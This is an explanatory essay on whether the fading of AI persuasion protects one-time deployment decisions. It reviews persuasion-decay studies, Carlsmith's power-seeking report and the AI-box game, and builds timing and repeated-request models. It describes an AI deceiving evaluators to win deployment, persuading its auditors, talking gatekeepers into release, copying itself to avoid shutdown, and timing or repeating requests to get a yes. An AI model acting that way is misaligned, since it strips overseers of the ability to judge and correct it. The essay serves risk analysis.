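# Momentary persuasion and one-time decisions to deploy AI systems

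## Why might it matter that persuasion fades?

Conversational AI systems can change people's opinions. In a typical experiment, a participant rates a policy, chats for about ten minutes with a language model (the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude) instructed to argue for it, and then rates the policy again. Agreement tends to go up, but when researchers return to the same people weeks or months later, most of the gain has usually gone. For many purposes this is good news, because a campaign cannot rely on a chat today to win votes next year.

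That persuasion fades is less obviously good news when the listeners decide what happens to AI systems. A board approving a release, or an engineer granting a system access to a company's servers, may need to say yes only once. If that approval releases a dangerous system that nobody can recall, it hardly matters that they later change their minds.

Some terms first. An attitude is how far a person favours something, and researchers usually measure it with a rating: Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, averaged three answers on scales from 0 to 100. A behavioural outcome is something the participant does. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, counted people as having signed a petition only if they went to a separate website, typed in their name and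 email address and clicked the button. For either kind of outcome, the persuasive effect is the difference between people who had the persuasive conversation and a control group who chatted with an AI about something neutral. Retention is the share of that effect that researchers can still measure later. If a conversation raises agreement by 10 points and 2 points remain after six months, retention is 20%. (In the contest with expert humans, Hackenburg and colleagues put it at 14% for the AI's effect on attitudes, five to ten months on.)

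Deployment means putting an AI system to use. The users may be the public, a few selected partners, or the developer's own staff, who often get a model first. A decider is a person or body with the power to approve, refuse or withdraw a deployment or a grant of access.

### The option of saying no

Nobody has to deploy a dangerous AI system. Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report written at the foundation Open Philanthropy, argues that this is not enough to rule out the danger, but he takes the point seriously. A technology can be hard to make safe without anyone using it in an unsafe state. If engineers could not build aeroplanes that stay up, people would not fly. Nobody would buy a cleaning robot that might kill the cat. Failures are also expensive. Carlsmith puts the direct cost to Boeing of the 737 MAX crashes at about $20 billion, with tens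 of billions more in cancelled orders. And if a system were dangerous enough, the people deciding whether to deploy it would be risking their own lives and those of their families.

The reassurance that persuasion fades bears mainly on the third of the six premises in Carlsmith's argument. His argument concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science, hacking and persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and understand how gaining power would affect those plans. The third premise is that developers will find it much harder to build such systems so that they don't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive enough to deploy. Carlsmith gives this a 40% chance, assuming that such systems are feasible and that there are strong incentives to build them. By multiplying the probabilities for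 all six premises, he estimated a roughly 5% chance that power-seeking AI destroys humanity's long-term potential by 2070, which he raised to over 10% in May 2022. He calls the numbers subjective and unstable, and they shouldn't be relied on heavily. His account of why anyone would decide to deploy such a system is more useful.

Some decision-makers will be wrong about the system, and others will see the risk but take it for profit, prestige or national power, or because a rival is close behind. Carlsmith imagines a laboratory that has engineered chimpanzees smarter than people. Given the right rewards of food and entertainment, they will design vaccines and win elections for their keepers, but they would also seize power if that got them more food. He thinks somebody would use them anyway. During a pandemic that the chimpanzees could stop, worries about what they might do later would seem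 remote.

A system with long-term aims of its own could pursue them better once deployed, so it would have a reason to behave well in tests, to be conspicuously useful, and to convince its developers that its aims match theirs. It would also have a reason to appeal to their consciences about how they treat it, whether or not the appeal had merit. Carlsmith expects the people deciding on deployment to know all this. He also expects cruder forms of this deception to appear first in weaker systems. But practice at catching those may not help much against a system far cleverer than the people judging it.

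Most of this is not the kind of persuasion that experimenters measure. The system passes its tests, and the deciders draw the natural conclusion from the results without anyone having argued with them. There is no obvious reason for such a belief to fade until somebody runs a better test. Carlsmith is unsure how common such deception would be. The system has to care about what happens after training, gain enough from deployment to justify the effort, and escape detection by people looking for this kind of deception. Without successful deception, he expects ordinary testing to reveal many of the problems, though he still thinks competition and overconfidence could lead people to deploy a bad system.

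Hackenburg and colleagues raise a more direct worry in their persuasion research, that AI systems with misaligned objectives could use persuasion to sway consequential decisions, including the judgments of the people auditing them. They did not test this. Their participants were paid volunteers from an online survey platform who rated government policies or chose how much of a £1 bonus to give to charity, and none were asked to approve an AI system.

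### The argument from a single yes

Suppose, though, that an AI could influence the people who decide. Would it help that the influence fades? A short argument says no.

1. One favourable decision is enough to let the harm through.
2. The influence has to work only at the moment of that decision.
3. Reversing the decision later is impossible, or comes too late.

Therefore the fading of persuasion gives no protection.

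If an AI won a one-time decision through a passing influence, the deciders' later regret would come too late to help, though this does not show that an AI would win. A decision is one-time in this sense if its consequences follow from a single approval and no later refusal could prevent them. A renewable approval is different because deciders review it and can withdraw it, so an AI that had won it through a passing influence would have to win it again.

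Any of the premises could be false. The first fails if a safety team, a chief executive and a regulator must all agree to a release. It is harder to reject when read as a claim about all developers together. Carlsmith points out that once many developers around the world can build such systems, caution by most of them is not enough, since the least careful may go ahead. A single yes from any developer is then sufficient, however many approvals the more careful ones require.

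The second premise is true almost by definition, but it leaves out the time between persuasion and the decision. People seldom vote during the conversation that persuades them. If they vote a week later, the effect has to last that week, and any fading in that time protects them. The argument applies only to fading after the vote.

Carlsmith's discussion of what he calls correction includes examples at both extremes of how easily a system can be stopped. A laboratory might notice that a system has tried to open a Bitcoin wallet, and shut it down. A system that has copied itself onto an unknown number of computers would be much harder to shut down. In an intermediate case that is easy to overlook, a deployed system behaves well for years because openly seeking power is not yet worth the risk. The people who decided to deploy it could still withdraw it, but they see no reason to.

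Carlsmith does not make the three-premise argument himself, and parts of his report count against it. He treats deployment as a single point in time and the deciders as a single mind, but says that both are simplifications. He notes that deployment can in practice be an ongoing process, in which many separate decisions each give a system somewhat more influence. He also thinks humans might well detect and correct a good deal of misaligned behaviour after deployment, with product recalls, new laws and international agreements following the worst incidents.

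### The AI-box experiment

The idea that an AI might need to persuade someone only once is much older than today's language models. Around 2000, some people who discussed superhuman AI proposed keeping it in a box, meaning sealed hardware with a single text channel to its makers, who would let it out once they trusted it. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2002), a writer on the dangers of AI, thought that such an AI would persuade its makers to let it out, and offered to test this with doubters in a game. In a private text chat of at least two hours, Yudkowsky would play the AI and the doubter would play the gatekeeper, who would receive $10 for refusing to release the AI for the whole chat.

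Nathan Russell took up the offer in March 2002 and David McFadzean in July, the second time for $20. Both let the AI out.

Those games had only two agreed rules, the minimum time and a promise of secrecy. Yudkowsky wrote a fuller protocol afterwards. The gatekeeper must keep talking but may refuse to release the AI for any reason or none. The AI player may lie, and makes up the results of any test the gatekeeper asks to run. If the gatekeeper asks for a cure for cancer, for example, the AI player can say that the AI has produced one. The AI player may not use real bribes, real threats or trickery, so typing the words of release by mistake does not release the AI. The gatekeeper alone decides whether to release it, and may not consult friends or insist that the AI address a committee. If the gatekeeper wants a week to think, the AI player can announce that a week has passed and resume the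 conversation.

The rule about the week removes the time in which persuasion could fade. Outside the game, during a week away from the conversation, its effect might wear off, a colleague might object, or somebody might look up a claim. In the game, that week lasts only as long as it takes to type a line. The experiment therefore cannot test the three premises, because its rules assume them. One person decides, the conversation and the decision happen in the same session, and play ends with the release, so changing one's mind the next morning has no effect on the result.

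It is also thin evidence about persuasion in general. In *Shut up and do the impossible!* (2008), Yudkowsky describes three further games, played after people began offering stakes of thousands of dollars. He won the first, lost the next two and gave up. In total he won three of five games, playing the AI in all of them. He suspected that the later opponents were just curious, not sincerely convinced that no AI could persuade them. Five games are too few to show whether the losses were due to that, the higher stakes or luck.

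Outsiders also can't find out what worked, because neither player may reveal anything except the outcome, and the transcripts remain unpublished. Yudkowsky's reason was that readers of a transcript would say they would never have fallen for it, and he was probably right. But secrecy also stops anyone from checking whether the winning arguments would work in a real release decision, where more than $10 is at stake, or whether they worked only because it was a game. Michael Wiik, on the mailing list where Yudkowsky announced the protocol, called it ridiculous and asked what would happen if the AI player lied. Yudkowsky (2002), in *Re: AI-Box Experiments*, replied that the gatekeeper has the final say on the rules and must personally send the message reporting the release. This is a decent answer to the suspicion that the AI player invented the wins, but it doesn't explain why the gatekeepers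 gave in.

Yudkowsky described the results as "strictly anecdotal evidence", which seems right. They cast doubt on the claim that a person who has firmly resolved to say no cannot be talked into saying yes. But they provide little evidence of how often that would happen, and a real AI might be a better or worse persuader than Yudkowsky. The page of rules also lists variants closer to a real institution, such as a committee whose members must all agree, or gatekeepers who can tell one another what the AI has told them in private, but Yudkowsky did not have time to run them.

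### Why short-lived influence might achieve little

The opposing view starts from those untried variants. It holds that decisions about powerful technology are slow, shared by several people and reviewed afterwards by others, so an influence that lasts a few days and works on one person will not get far. In a forum thread on *The AI Box Experiment*, a commenter called Arenamontanus passed on a colleague's point that real prisoners are a counterexample to the box game. Presumably many of them argue for their release, and very few get out that way. A jailer belongs to a system that checks decisions and punishes disloyalty, and a system can be much harder to convince than a person. The example is good but has one large gap, because a prison gains nothing by letting a prisoner go, whereas an AI developer has spent a great deal of money on its AI and would like to see it in use.

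An episode at Google in 2022 comes closer to the case. *Artificial Influence* (2023) recounts that the engineer Blake Lemoine was checking whether LaMDA, a language model built for conversation, used discriminatory language, and came to believe while talking with it that it was sentient. A supervisor dismissed the claim and placed him on administrative leave. The model had persuaded an insider without anyone intending it to, but it did not sway the organisation. Lemoine's belief went no further inside the company because a second person, with more authority, did not share it, not because it faded. He remained convinced long enough to go public.

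Colleagues who can overrule a persuaded person are a safeguard even if the persuasion lasts for life, but delay is a safeguard only if the persuasion weakens in the meantime. The measured rate of fading therefore matters a great deal to how well delay works. The opposing view tends not to distinguish between these two safeguards.

Baum, Berinsky and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Persuasion*, observe that the decay of persuasive effects may ease concern about the broad impact of partisan media on polarisation. They also note another common assumption, that effects build up over repeated exposures, which is less reassuring for a decider who talks with an AI system every day before the vote. However, Schoenegger and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, found that people complied less over repeated interactions once the AI's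 unreliability had been revealed. This would help a decider only if they found out before the vote that the system had been wrong.

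## How quickly do the effects of persuasion fade?

Researchers had been studying how long persuasion lasts, mostly in election campaigns, for decades before chatbots could make persuasive arguments. Their estimates range from a couple of days to many months, depending on the persuader, the audience and what the audience was being persuaded of.

### Advertisements, articles and doorsteps

For *How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?*, Gerber, Gimpel and colleagues (2011) ran an experiment early in the 2006 race for governor of Texas. They randomly assigned when television advertisements for the incumbent, Rick Perry, would start in each media market and how many would run. They tracked opinion with a telephone poll while the campaign ran about $2 million of television and radio advertising. Perry stood 4.73 percentage points higher in weeks when the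 advertisements ran, according to a summary by J-PAL, a research network that runs randomised trials. A week later the difference was −0.17 points, so no measurable effect remained.

Daily data can show changes that weekly figures miss. *How Quickly We Forget* (Hill, Lo and colleagues, 2013) matched about 12,000 interviews from the last two months of the 2000 presidential campaign to the advertisements that had run in each person's area up to the day of the interview. An advertisement's effect on voting intention halved in about four days, but roughly 5 to 10% remained after six weeks. In the 2006 races for governor, Senate and House, the half-life was one or two days, and the researchers found no lasting effect. Nobody randomised these advertisements, so the estimates depend on how well the researchers separated their effects from those of other campaign activity in the final weeks.

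They also looked at actual votes by county in the 2000 election. Per viewing, advertisements shown the day before the election had about 28 times the effect of those shown in the previous six weeks. So advertisements changed votes even though most of their effect on opinions would have faded within a week.

Hill and colleagues explain the pattern by two ways of forming an opinion. Some people update their opinion as they receive a message, and keep the updated opinion after forgetting the message itself. More often, people form an opinion when asked for one, using whatever comes to mind, so a message stops affecting their opinion once they forget it. They cite an experiment by Chong and Druckman (2011) in which the effect of strong arguments had mostly worn off after 21 days, except among the few participants most inclined to effortful thinking. This would make delay less useful for decisions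 to deploy AI systems, because the people who approve those systems presumably have to think hard about them as part of their job. But Baum and colleagues cite earlier work by Chong and Druckman for the opposite pattern, so it would be unwise to rely on this finding.

Baum and colleagues' own three experiments, on partisan news, gave mixed results. Participants saw short articles or a video clip from Fox News or MSNBC, or something about food for comparison, and answered the same questions again a week later. People who watched an MSNBC clip about large technology companies wanted to break up an average of 0.49 more companies, from a list of nine, than the comparison group did. After a week the difference was 0.23. Fox articles on the same subject lowered the number by 0.21 on the day and by almost nothing a week later. In the marijuana experiment, which ran for two weeks, the effect of a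 Fox article rose from 0.14 to 0.22 standard deviations, but that increase is well within the margin of error.

In *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion*, Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018) found that op-eds shifted readers' views by about half a point on a seven-point scale, and that the shift lasted at least a month.

The best-known case of lasting change is deep canvassing, in which a canvasser listens and talks about personal experience on the doorstep instead of reciting a script. Broockman and Kalla (2016) found that a single conversation of about ten minutes reduced prejudice against transgender people for at least three months. Such lasting effects seem to be the exception in campaigning. Kalla and Broockman warn campaigns that voters have often forgotten early persuasion by Election Day.

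### Conversations with AI

A chat with an AI system resembles the doorstep more than the television, in that the persuader can answer objections. Its effects also seem to last longer than those of advertisements. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had UK adults discuss political issues with language models, for nine minutes on average. A month after the first of their three studies, which had 29,560 participants, they went back to people who had talked with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024. In one set of conversations 36% of the immediate effect was left, and in the other 42%. (Models that they told to imitate deep canvassing persuaded people less, on the day, than models told simply to be as persuasive as possible. Whether that smaller effect would have lasted longer is unknown.)

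In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (*Nature*, 2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues had an AI argue for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 US election. They estimate that 34% of the shift in candidate preference (95% interval 23 to 44%) remained more than a month later.

They reached that figure with an unusual, preregistered method that tests whether the people who moved most during the conversation were still furthest from where they had started a month later. The result would be 1 if everyone kept all of their movement and 0 if nobody kept any. The more obvious method is to compare, after a month, the people who heard the case for Harris with those who heard the case for Trump. This gives 26% of the original difference, but the estimate is so noisy that the true value could be zero. In simulations, the preregistered method detected real persistence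 about twice as often. However, it counts any change during the conversation as the AI's effect. The researchers reply that only about eight minutes separated the ratings before and after the conversation, which left little time for anything else to intervene.

In their exploratory results on voting, the effect on the stated probability of voting for Harris hardly fell, from 3.1 points to 3.0, while the effect for Trump fell from 2.2 points to almost exactly zero. Nobody predicted this difference, and it may well be due to chance.

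More of the effect remained in an immigration experiment by Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), reported in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*. Their chatbot, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, argued that illegal immigrants should qualify for lower tuition fees at state colleges. It moved participants by 0.36 points on a five-point scale, and 0.21 points of that shift (57%) remained five weeks later. The researchers had based the chatbot's instructions on training materials from the canvassing experiments, but those may not be why the effect lasted. A three-minute video of a teacher arguing for the same policy retained 56% of its effect, so the issue or the participants could explain the result equally well.

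The longest follow-up comes from Hackenburg and colleagues' comparison of AI with human experts. In its three studies of opinion, people in the UK exchanged typed messages with an unidentified partner for about 14 minutes, on one of ten policies. Ordinary survey workers moved opinion by 4.7 points, professional canvassers by 6.9, and elite debaters, including four world champions, by 8.3. The debaters reached 9.7 points after eight hours of coaching with the AI that had beaten them. The AI systems moved opinion by about 14 points. Most of their lead came from writing more text. When the researchers held an AI to the debaters' message length and typing speed, it did no better than the coached debaters.

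Persuasion that relies on making many claims should fade fast. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, which left people little time to argue with any of them, and psychologists have long held that opinions adopted without much scrutiny tend not to last. In September 2026 the researchers invited everyone back, and 2,782 people from these three studies rated the policies again, typically about ten months after the conversation. In this group, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points on the day of the conversation to 1.9 (95% interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

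The AI kept 14% of its effect and the humans kept 5%. The intervals are too wide to conclude that persuasion by AI lasts longer, and Hackenburg and colleagues claim only that the AI kept at least as large a share. But there is no sign that the AI's effects were unusually short-lived. The researchers had not preregistered this follow-up. In a separate experiment on donations in the same paper, they detected no effect on a new donation after four and a half months.

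### Little or no loss after two weeks

Some experiments found hardly any fading, but they followed people for only two weeks, and most were small. Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, had 124 people work through 20 moral dilemmas with a chatbot that reasoned either from rules or from consequences. Participants moved towards their chatbot's way of reasoning. Mahjabin and Baten (2026), in *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue*, gave 400 people either a guided exercise about the limits of their own knowledge or an unrelated chat. The exercise raised intellectual humility scores by 0.19 points more than the chat did, on a seven-point scale, and the gain was the same two weeks later.

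In the smallest of these experiments, *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), 53 people discussed wrongdoing with a chatbot, and 47 returned two weeks later. When the chatbot had argued for leniency, ratings of how immoral an act was fell from 7.5 to 7.0 on a nine-point scale, and were 6.8 at the two-week follow-up. By then, the overall effect on how severely people wanted to punish the wrongdoer had disappeared.

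Failing to detect a decline is much weaker evidence than showing there was none. In the experiment by Lyu and colleagues, the gap between the two groups shrank in two weeks by about 40% on the measure of rule-based thinking (from 0.90 to 0.53 standard deviations) and by about 25% on the measure of consequence-based thinking (from 0.98 to 0.73), though they describe the decay as slight. Mahjabin and Baten's estimate of the loss is close to zero, but its 95% interval includes a loss of nearly half the original gain.

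Another difficulty with Teng and colleagues' design is that their chatbot pushed high ratings down and low ratings up, and extreme ratings tend to move towards the middle anyway when people give them a second time. They report that further analyses ruled this out as the explanation, but with 47 participants, the experiment is worth repeating.

Even if the results hold up, they may not apply to policy opinions. Working through 20 dilemmas one by one, or inventing examples of one's own fallibility, takes effortful thinking, which should have lasting effects according to Hill and colleagues' account.

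### The shape of the curve

The table lists the AI experiments in order of time. The percentages for Lyu and colleagues come from the differences between their two groups, because they had no neutral comparison group.

| Experiment | Subject | Time since conversation | Share of effect left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahjabin and Baten | Intellectual humility | 2 weeks | About 100% |
| Teng and colleagues | Moral judgements | 2 weeks | No loss detected |
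| Lyu and colleagues | Moral outlook | 2 weeks | 59% and 74% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, GPT-4o | UK political issues | 1 month | 36% and 42% |
| Lin and colleagues | US presidential candidates | Over 1 month | 34% |
| Chen and colleagues | Immigration | 5 weeks | 57% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, contest with experts | UK policies | 5 to 10 months | 14% |

These figures don't fit the simplest model, in which the effect shrinks by the same proportion every month. If 39% of the effect is left after one month, which is the midpoint of the two GPT-4o results, then 0.39 to the tenth power, or less than a hundredth of 1%, would be left after ten months. An effect of 12.9 points would have shrunk to about a thousandth of a point. Hackenburg and colleagues measured 1.9 points, and even the bottom of their interval, 0.4, is several hundred times larger than that.

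If the effect faded at a constant rate, people would have to keep about 82% of it each month for 14% to remain after ten months, or about 71% for 3% to remain, which is the bottom of the interval. In the experiments on political opinion that followed up after about a month, people had kept between 34 and 57%. So either the loss slows down, or the effects in the later study lasted far better from the start. The second explanation remains possible because the later study used newer, more persuasive models and different issues, and nobody measured its effects at one month.

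It seems more likely that the decay slows over time, because this pattern also appears within single studies. Baum and colleagues summarise the op-ed research as showing that effects fell by about half in ten days and then did not fall further for up to a month. *Repeated Messaging Increases the Durability of Political Persuasion*, a five-wave survey experiment with 2,588 people on climate change, found that 32% of the effect of a single message was left after one week. At that rate almost nothing would remain after eight weeks, but 6 to 8% of people were still persuaded. Hill and colleagues fitted several curves to their advertising data, and curves with a steep early drop and a long tail fitted slightly better than a constant rate of decay. The choice of curve changed the estimated half-life from 11 days with a constant rate to two days with one of the steeper curves.

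Such a tail would appear if the effect faded faster for some people or opinions than for others. Suppose that 14% of the effect is permanent and the rest fades at a constant rate. To match 39% at one month, the fading part needs a half-life of about 17 days. A power curve, which psychologists often fit to data on forgetting, is another candidate. In one version, the share left after t days is (1 + t)^(−d). With d at 0.27, the curve matches the 39% at 30 days and predicts about 21% after ten months, which is a little above the measured figure but within its margin of error.

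Both curves fit, as many others would, because there are only two points to fit. But they differ in the first week. After seven days, 79% of the effect remains under the mixture and 57% under the power curve. This is a large difference for someone who votes a week after a conversation, and the experiments in the table can't show which figure is closer, because none of them measured the effect again before two weeks.

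In *Durable attitude change using active processing* (2025), a University of Waterloo thesis, a GPT-3.5 chatbot argued about free trade and legal markets in kidneys. Most of the attitude changes remained after one week. After seven weeks, only the arguments told as stories still had an effect, although the overall change across all arguments was still detectable at eighteen weeks. These results fit a long tail of lasting effects, but measuring the same people's attitudes after a day, a week, a month and a year would provide better evidence.

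### What follow-up surveys miss

Many participants never return for the second survey. Baum and colleagues got back 61%, 54% and about 39% of their participants in three experiments. Chen and colleagues got back about two-thirds, as did Hackenburg and colleagues in the contest with experts. If people who enjoyed the conversation or who care about politics are more likely to return, the result describes them rather than everyone who was persuaded.

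In one check, Lin and colleagues assumed that all of the roughly 16% of participants who dropped out had reverted to their original opinion. This harsh assumption lowered the estimate from 34% to 25%, and it would lower the 14% in the contest with experts to about 10%. Hackenburg and colleagues found that people came back at similar rates whether they had talked with an AI or a human, and that the AI's lead remained after correcting for dropout. These findings support the comparison between AI and human persuaders more than they support the 14% itself.

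The first measurement can also overstate persuasion. *The Persistence of Survey Experimental Treatment Effects* discusses the possibility that participants at first give the answer they think the researchers want, and later stop doing so. Some of the persuasion that seemed to fade would then never have happened, and the real persuasion would last longer than the percentages suggest. At the second measurement, people may remember their earlier answers and repeat them, which would make persuasion seem to last longer than it does. This is more plausible after two weeks than after ten months.

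An average also doesn't show how the remaining effect is distributed across people. If 14% of an effect remains, everyone may have kept about a seventh of their shift, or about one person in seven may have kept all of it. The difference matters to a company worried about a single persuaded executive.

Baum and colleagues suggest that opinions revert faster when people encounter opposing information in daily life, and ten months of British news contains plenty of it about British policy. A decider inside an AI company might hear more objections than that, or fewer. The decider might also hear from the AI again, but almost all of the experiments above tested a single session. In the climate experiment, three messages instead of one raised the share of the effect that remained after a week from 32% to 83%, but the advantage was gone by eight weeks. *Talk2AI* (2026), which collects more than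 30,000 turns of conversation in which people discussed one topic with the same model over four weeks, should help researchers study repetition.

That advantage might have lasted if the messages had kept coming. Hill and colleagues argue that steady communication can sustain a short-lived effect indefinitely. Baum and colleagues used news articles to try to find out whether repeated exposure also produces a larger effect, but calculated that a proper test would need more participants than anyone could realistically recruit.

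## How much influence must remain when the decision is made?

Whether a fading effect changes a decision depends on how close the decision-maker already was to saying yes. A simple model can only illustrate this, because nobody has measured what persuasion does to people who approve AI systems.

Put a decider's support for a deployment on a scale from 0 to 100, and suppose that the decider approves if support reaches some threshold. The gap, g, is the number of points missing before any persuasion. A conversation adds E points at once, and a share r(t) of them remains after a time t. The decider approves if

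E × r(t) ≥ g

so retention at the time of the decision has to be at least g/E. Support the day before doesn't count, and neither does support the day after.

The example sets E at 12.9 points, the AI's immediate effect in Hackenburg and colleagues' contest between AI and human experts. After ten months, 1.9 points remained. That study has no figure for one month, so the example uses the 39% of the effect that remained after one month in Hackenburg and colleagues' earlier work with GPT-4o, which gives 5.0 points.

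A decider who starts 5 points short of the approval threshold approves right after the conversation, is almost exactly at the threshold a month later, and refuses after ten months. One who starts 10 points short approves only while at least 78% of the conversation's effect remains. That lasts about a week with the mixture of permanent and fading effects, but only a day and a half with the power curve. If the conversation is on Monday and the vote is on Friday, this decider approves under the mixture and refuses under the power curve.

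A decider who is 15 points short never approves. The persuader would need a larger effect, not a longer-lasting one. If the conversation moved people twice as far, this decider would approve for between six and sixteen days.

So in this example, fading can change the outcome only for deciders who start between 1.9 and 12.9 points short of saying yes. Closer deciders would still say yes after ten months, and those further away would have said no even before the effect faded.

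### Deciders who are not average

The sharp line at 12.9 points comes from assuming that every decider moves as much as the average survey participant, but people differ a great deal in how far a conversation moves them. In the contest with experts, 48% of those who started out opposed to a policy supported it after talking with the AI, compared with 24 to 34% for the various groups of human persuaders. Some of them may have needed only a small shift to change sides.

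Starting attitudes matter too, but how they matter can't safely be generalized to boardroom decisions. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants spoke with a model that argued something had gone too far, argued it had not gone far enough, or had no instructions to persuade. Opinions shifted in all three conditions. When the model argued "not far enough" or had no instructions to persuade, the shift was larger among people who initially disagreed with it. The researchers found no reliable difference of that kind when it argued "too far".

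Suppose that individual shifts in the example follow a bell curve with a mean of 12.9 points and an invented standard deviation of 15, and that everyone loses the same share of their shift over time. The table gives the resulting chance that a decider is over the threshold.

| Points short | Straight after the conversation | After one month | After ten months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 70% | 50% | 8% |
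| 10 | 58% | 20% | Under 0.1% |
| 15 | 44% | 4% | Under 0.1% |

The decider who previously could never approve now has a 44% chance of approving. Fading matters for this person, because a month's wait cuts the chance to 4% if everyone loses the same share of their shift. If 39% of people instead kept their whole shift for a month and the others lost all of it, the average shift would be the same, but the chance after a month would be 17%. After ten months it would be about 7%. The published averages fit both cases.

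The 12.9 figure is also doubtful for a professional. The AI's lead over human persuaders was somewhat smaller among participants who knew more about the issue (5.4 points against 7.0). This only weakly suggests that experts are harder to persuade, because it compares the AI with humans rather than measuring the AI's own effect. On the other hand, a decider may spend many hours with a system that the company hopes to release, far longer than the participants did.

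### Who picks the date

Suppose first that the date is fixed, and everybody knows the board will vote on the last Friday of the month. *Electoral Campaigns as Dynamic Contests* (Acharya, Grillo and colleagues, 2023) works out how two candidates with limited budgets should spend them before an election with a fixed date. In each period, a candidate's lead shrinks to a fraction δ (delta) of its previous size, and both candidates' spending and some luck push it up or down. Whoever leads on election day wins. A push made k periods before the last one therefore has only δ^k times the effect of the same push in the last period.

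If leads don't decay (δ = 1), the candidates spread their money evenly, because each extra dollar spent in the same week buys less than the one before. If leads do decay, spending grows at a constant rate as the election approaches, and faster decay makes it grow faster. Hill and colleagues estimated a half-life of roughly four days for presidential advertisements in 2000. With a four-day half-life, δ is 0.84 per day, and a push made a week before the last day counts about 30% as much as one made on the last day.

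Fading influence gives little protection in a one-time decision if the persuader can reach the decider until the end. The fading makes early conversations less worthwhile, so the persuader saves the effort for later. In a model by Marinelli (2007), as described by Acharya and colleagues, an advertiser with no opponent spends nothing for a while before a product launch on a known date, then as much as possible until the launch.

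Warnings may fade as well. In the election model's equilibrium, both candidates spend the same share of their remaining budgets in every period, so the efforts of equally matched candidates cancel out. A safety team that made its case a month before the vote would not cancel out the influence of an AI system that kept talking with board members until the morning of the meeting. If some members privately make up their minds before the meeting, efforts to persuade them should shift earlier, as campaign spending does in the model when voters can cast their ballots early.

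A persuader who can choose when the decision is made has an easier task, because they can ask for it at the end of the conversation, when 100% of the effect remains. Anyone who began up to 12.9 points short of agreeing then says yes.

A persuader benefits from choosing when the decision is made, even if it never misleads anyone and its influence doesn't fade. *Research and the Approval Process* (Henry and Ottaviani, 2019) studies a company that pays for research on a product and an evaluator who can irreversibly approve it. The results are public, and the evaluator interprets them correctly. The company wants approval whether the product is good or bad. If it can choose when to stop the research and make a single take-it-or-leave-it request, it stops as soon as the evaluator would barely prefer approval to rejection, and gives up if the results become too discouraging.

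An example with invented numbers shows how much the evaluator loses from this. Suppose approving a good product is worth 1 to the evaluator and approving a bad one is worth −9. The evaluator breaks even at a 90% probability that the product is good, since 0.9 × 1 = 0.1 × 9. Suppose also that half of all products are good, and that research is quick and nearly free. The company then gets every good product approved, along with about 11% of the bad ones, because it stops its research once the probability reaches 90%. The evaluator's gains from the good products and losses from the bad ones cancel exactly, so it does no better than if it had refused every product without looking at the evidence.

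An evaluator who can postpone the decision and wait for more research demands more than 90%. Henry and Ottaviani compare the two arrangements with the history of American drug regulation. Early in the twentieth century, companies could essentially take a drug to market when they liked. A 1938 law, passed after a medicine containing a toxic solvent killed about 106 people, required them to submit safety data first, and the regulator gradually gained the power to ask for more. Under stricter standards, companies abandon some good products when research is expensive. In the model, once research costs and delay are large enough, letting the company choose the timing often gives the better combined result for the company and the evaluator.

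In the threshold model, postponing a decision lets persuasion wear off even if no new evidence arrives. After a week, the 12.9 points have shrunk to between 7 and 10. But a decider over the threshold wants to approve now and sees no need to wait. The power to postpone is therefore more useful when the procedure already requires a wait than when the persuaded person has to ask for one.

The best evidence on how much control over the date achieves in practice comes from local referendums, and it is mixed. Meredith (2009), in *The Strategic Timing of Direct Democracy*, found that Wisconsin school boards scheduled their referendums in ways that fitted the preferences of the people likely to vote. But *Election Timing, Electorate Composition, and Policy Outcomes* (2018), which covers more than 10,000 school tax referendums, found that although timing changes who votes, its likely effect on results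 is modest. Both studies concern timing that changes who votes. Timing a decision for a moment when the same voters are persuaded might work better or worse.

### Asking again and having to ask again

The number of decisions matters as much as their timing. Suppose that an AI system, or someone acting for it, needs only one yes and can keep asking. If each request succeeds with probability p and the requests are independent, the chance of at least one yes in n requests is

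1 − (1 − p)^n

With p at 5%, one request will probably fail. Fourteen requests succeed at least once with a probability of about 51%.

Suppose instead that the approval must be renewed and the system has to pass every review. If the chance of passing each review is p, the chance of passing n reviews is p^n. With an 80% chance at each review, the chance of passing five in a row is only about 33%. This is lower than the chance of success for a persuader who nearly always loses but needs only one approval across repeated attempts.

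People sometimes try again after a proposal is rejected. *The aftermath of ballot box success and failure* (Gill, Lang and Pearson-Merkowitz, 2023) examined 1,640 American referendums on preserving open land, held by 1,031 municipalities between 1988 and 2012. It compared places where the first referendum barely failed with places where it barely passed. Those where it failed went on to hold about 0.5 more referendums on average, and to pass about 0.28 more. Second attempts succeeded about half the time, and the researchers found no systematic pattern of changes to the proposals. Half is far more than 5%, but most of these proposals had nearly passed before, and nothing suggests that a board which has firmly refused an AI system would be as likely to accept it on a second attempt.

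People who ask repeatedly also learn from the answers. Oregon school districts could put a failed budget to the voters again a limited number of times, and in *If at First You Don't Succeed*, Ladha, Romer and Rosenthal built a model to estimate how much officials learned about the voters in the process. If a persuader learns from each refusal, p rises from one request to the next and the formula understates the danger. A cap on the number of requests reduces the danger. With three requests at 5% each, the chance that at least one succeeds is only 14%.

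Governments have used second votes both to seek approval for a proposal that voters rejected and to let voters reconsider one they approved. The Loop's *Voting once or voting twice?* notes that Danish and Irish voters dropped their opposition to European treaties when their governments asked again with a better case. It also argues for double referendums, in which voters are asked to confirm a decision once they know what it means in practice.

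### What independence assumes

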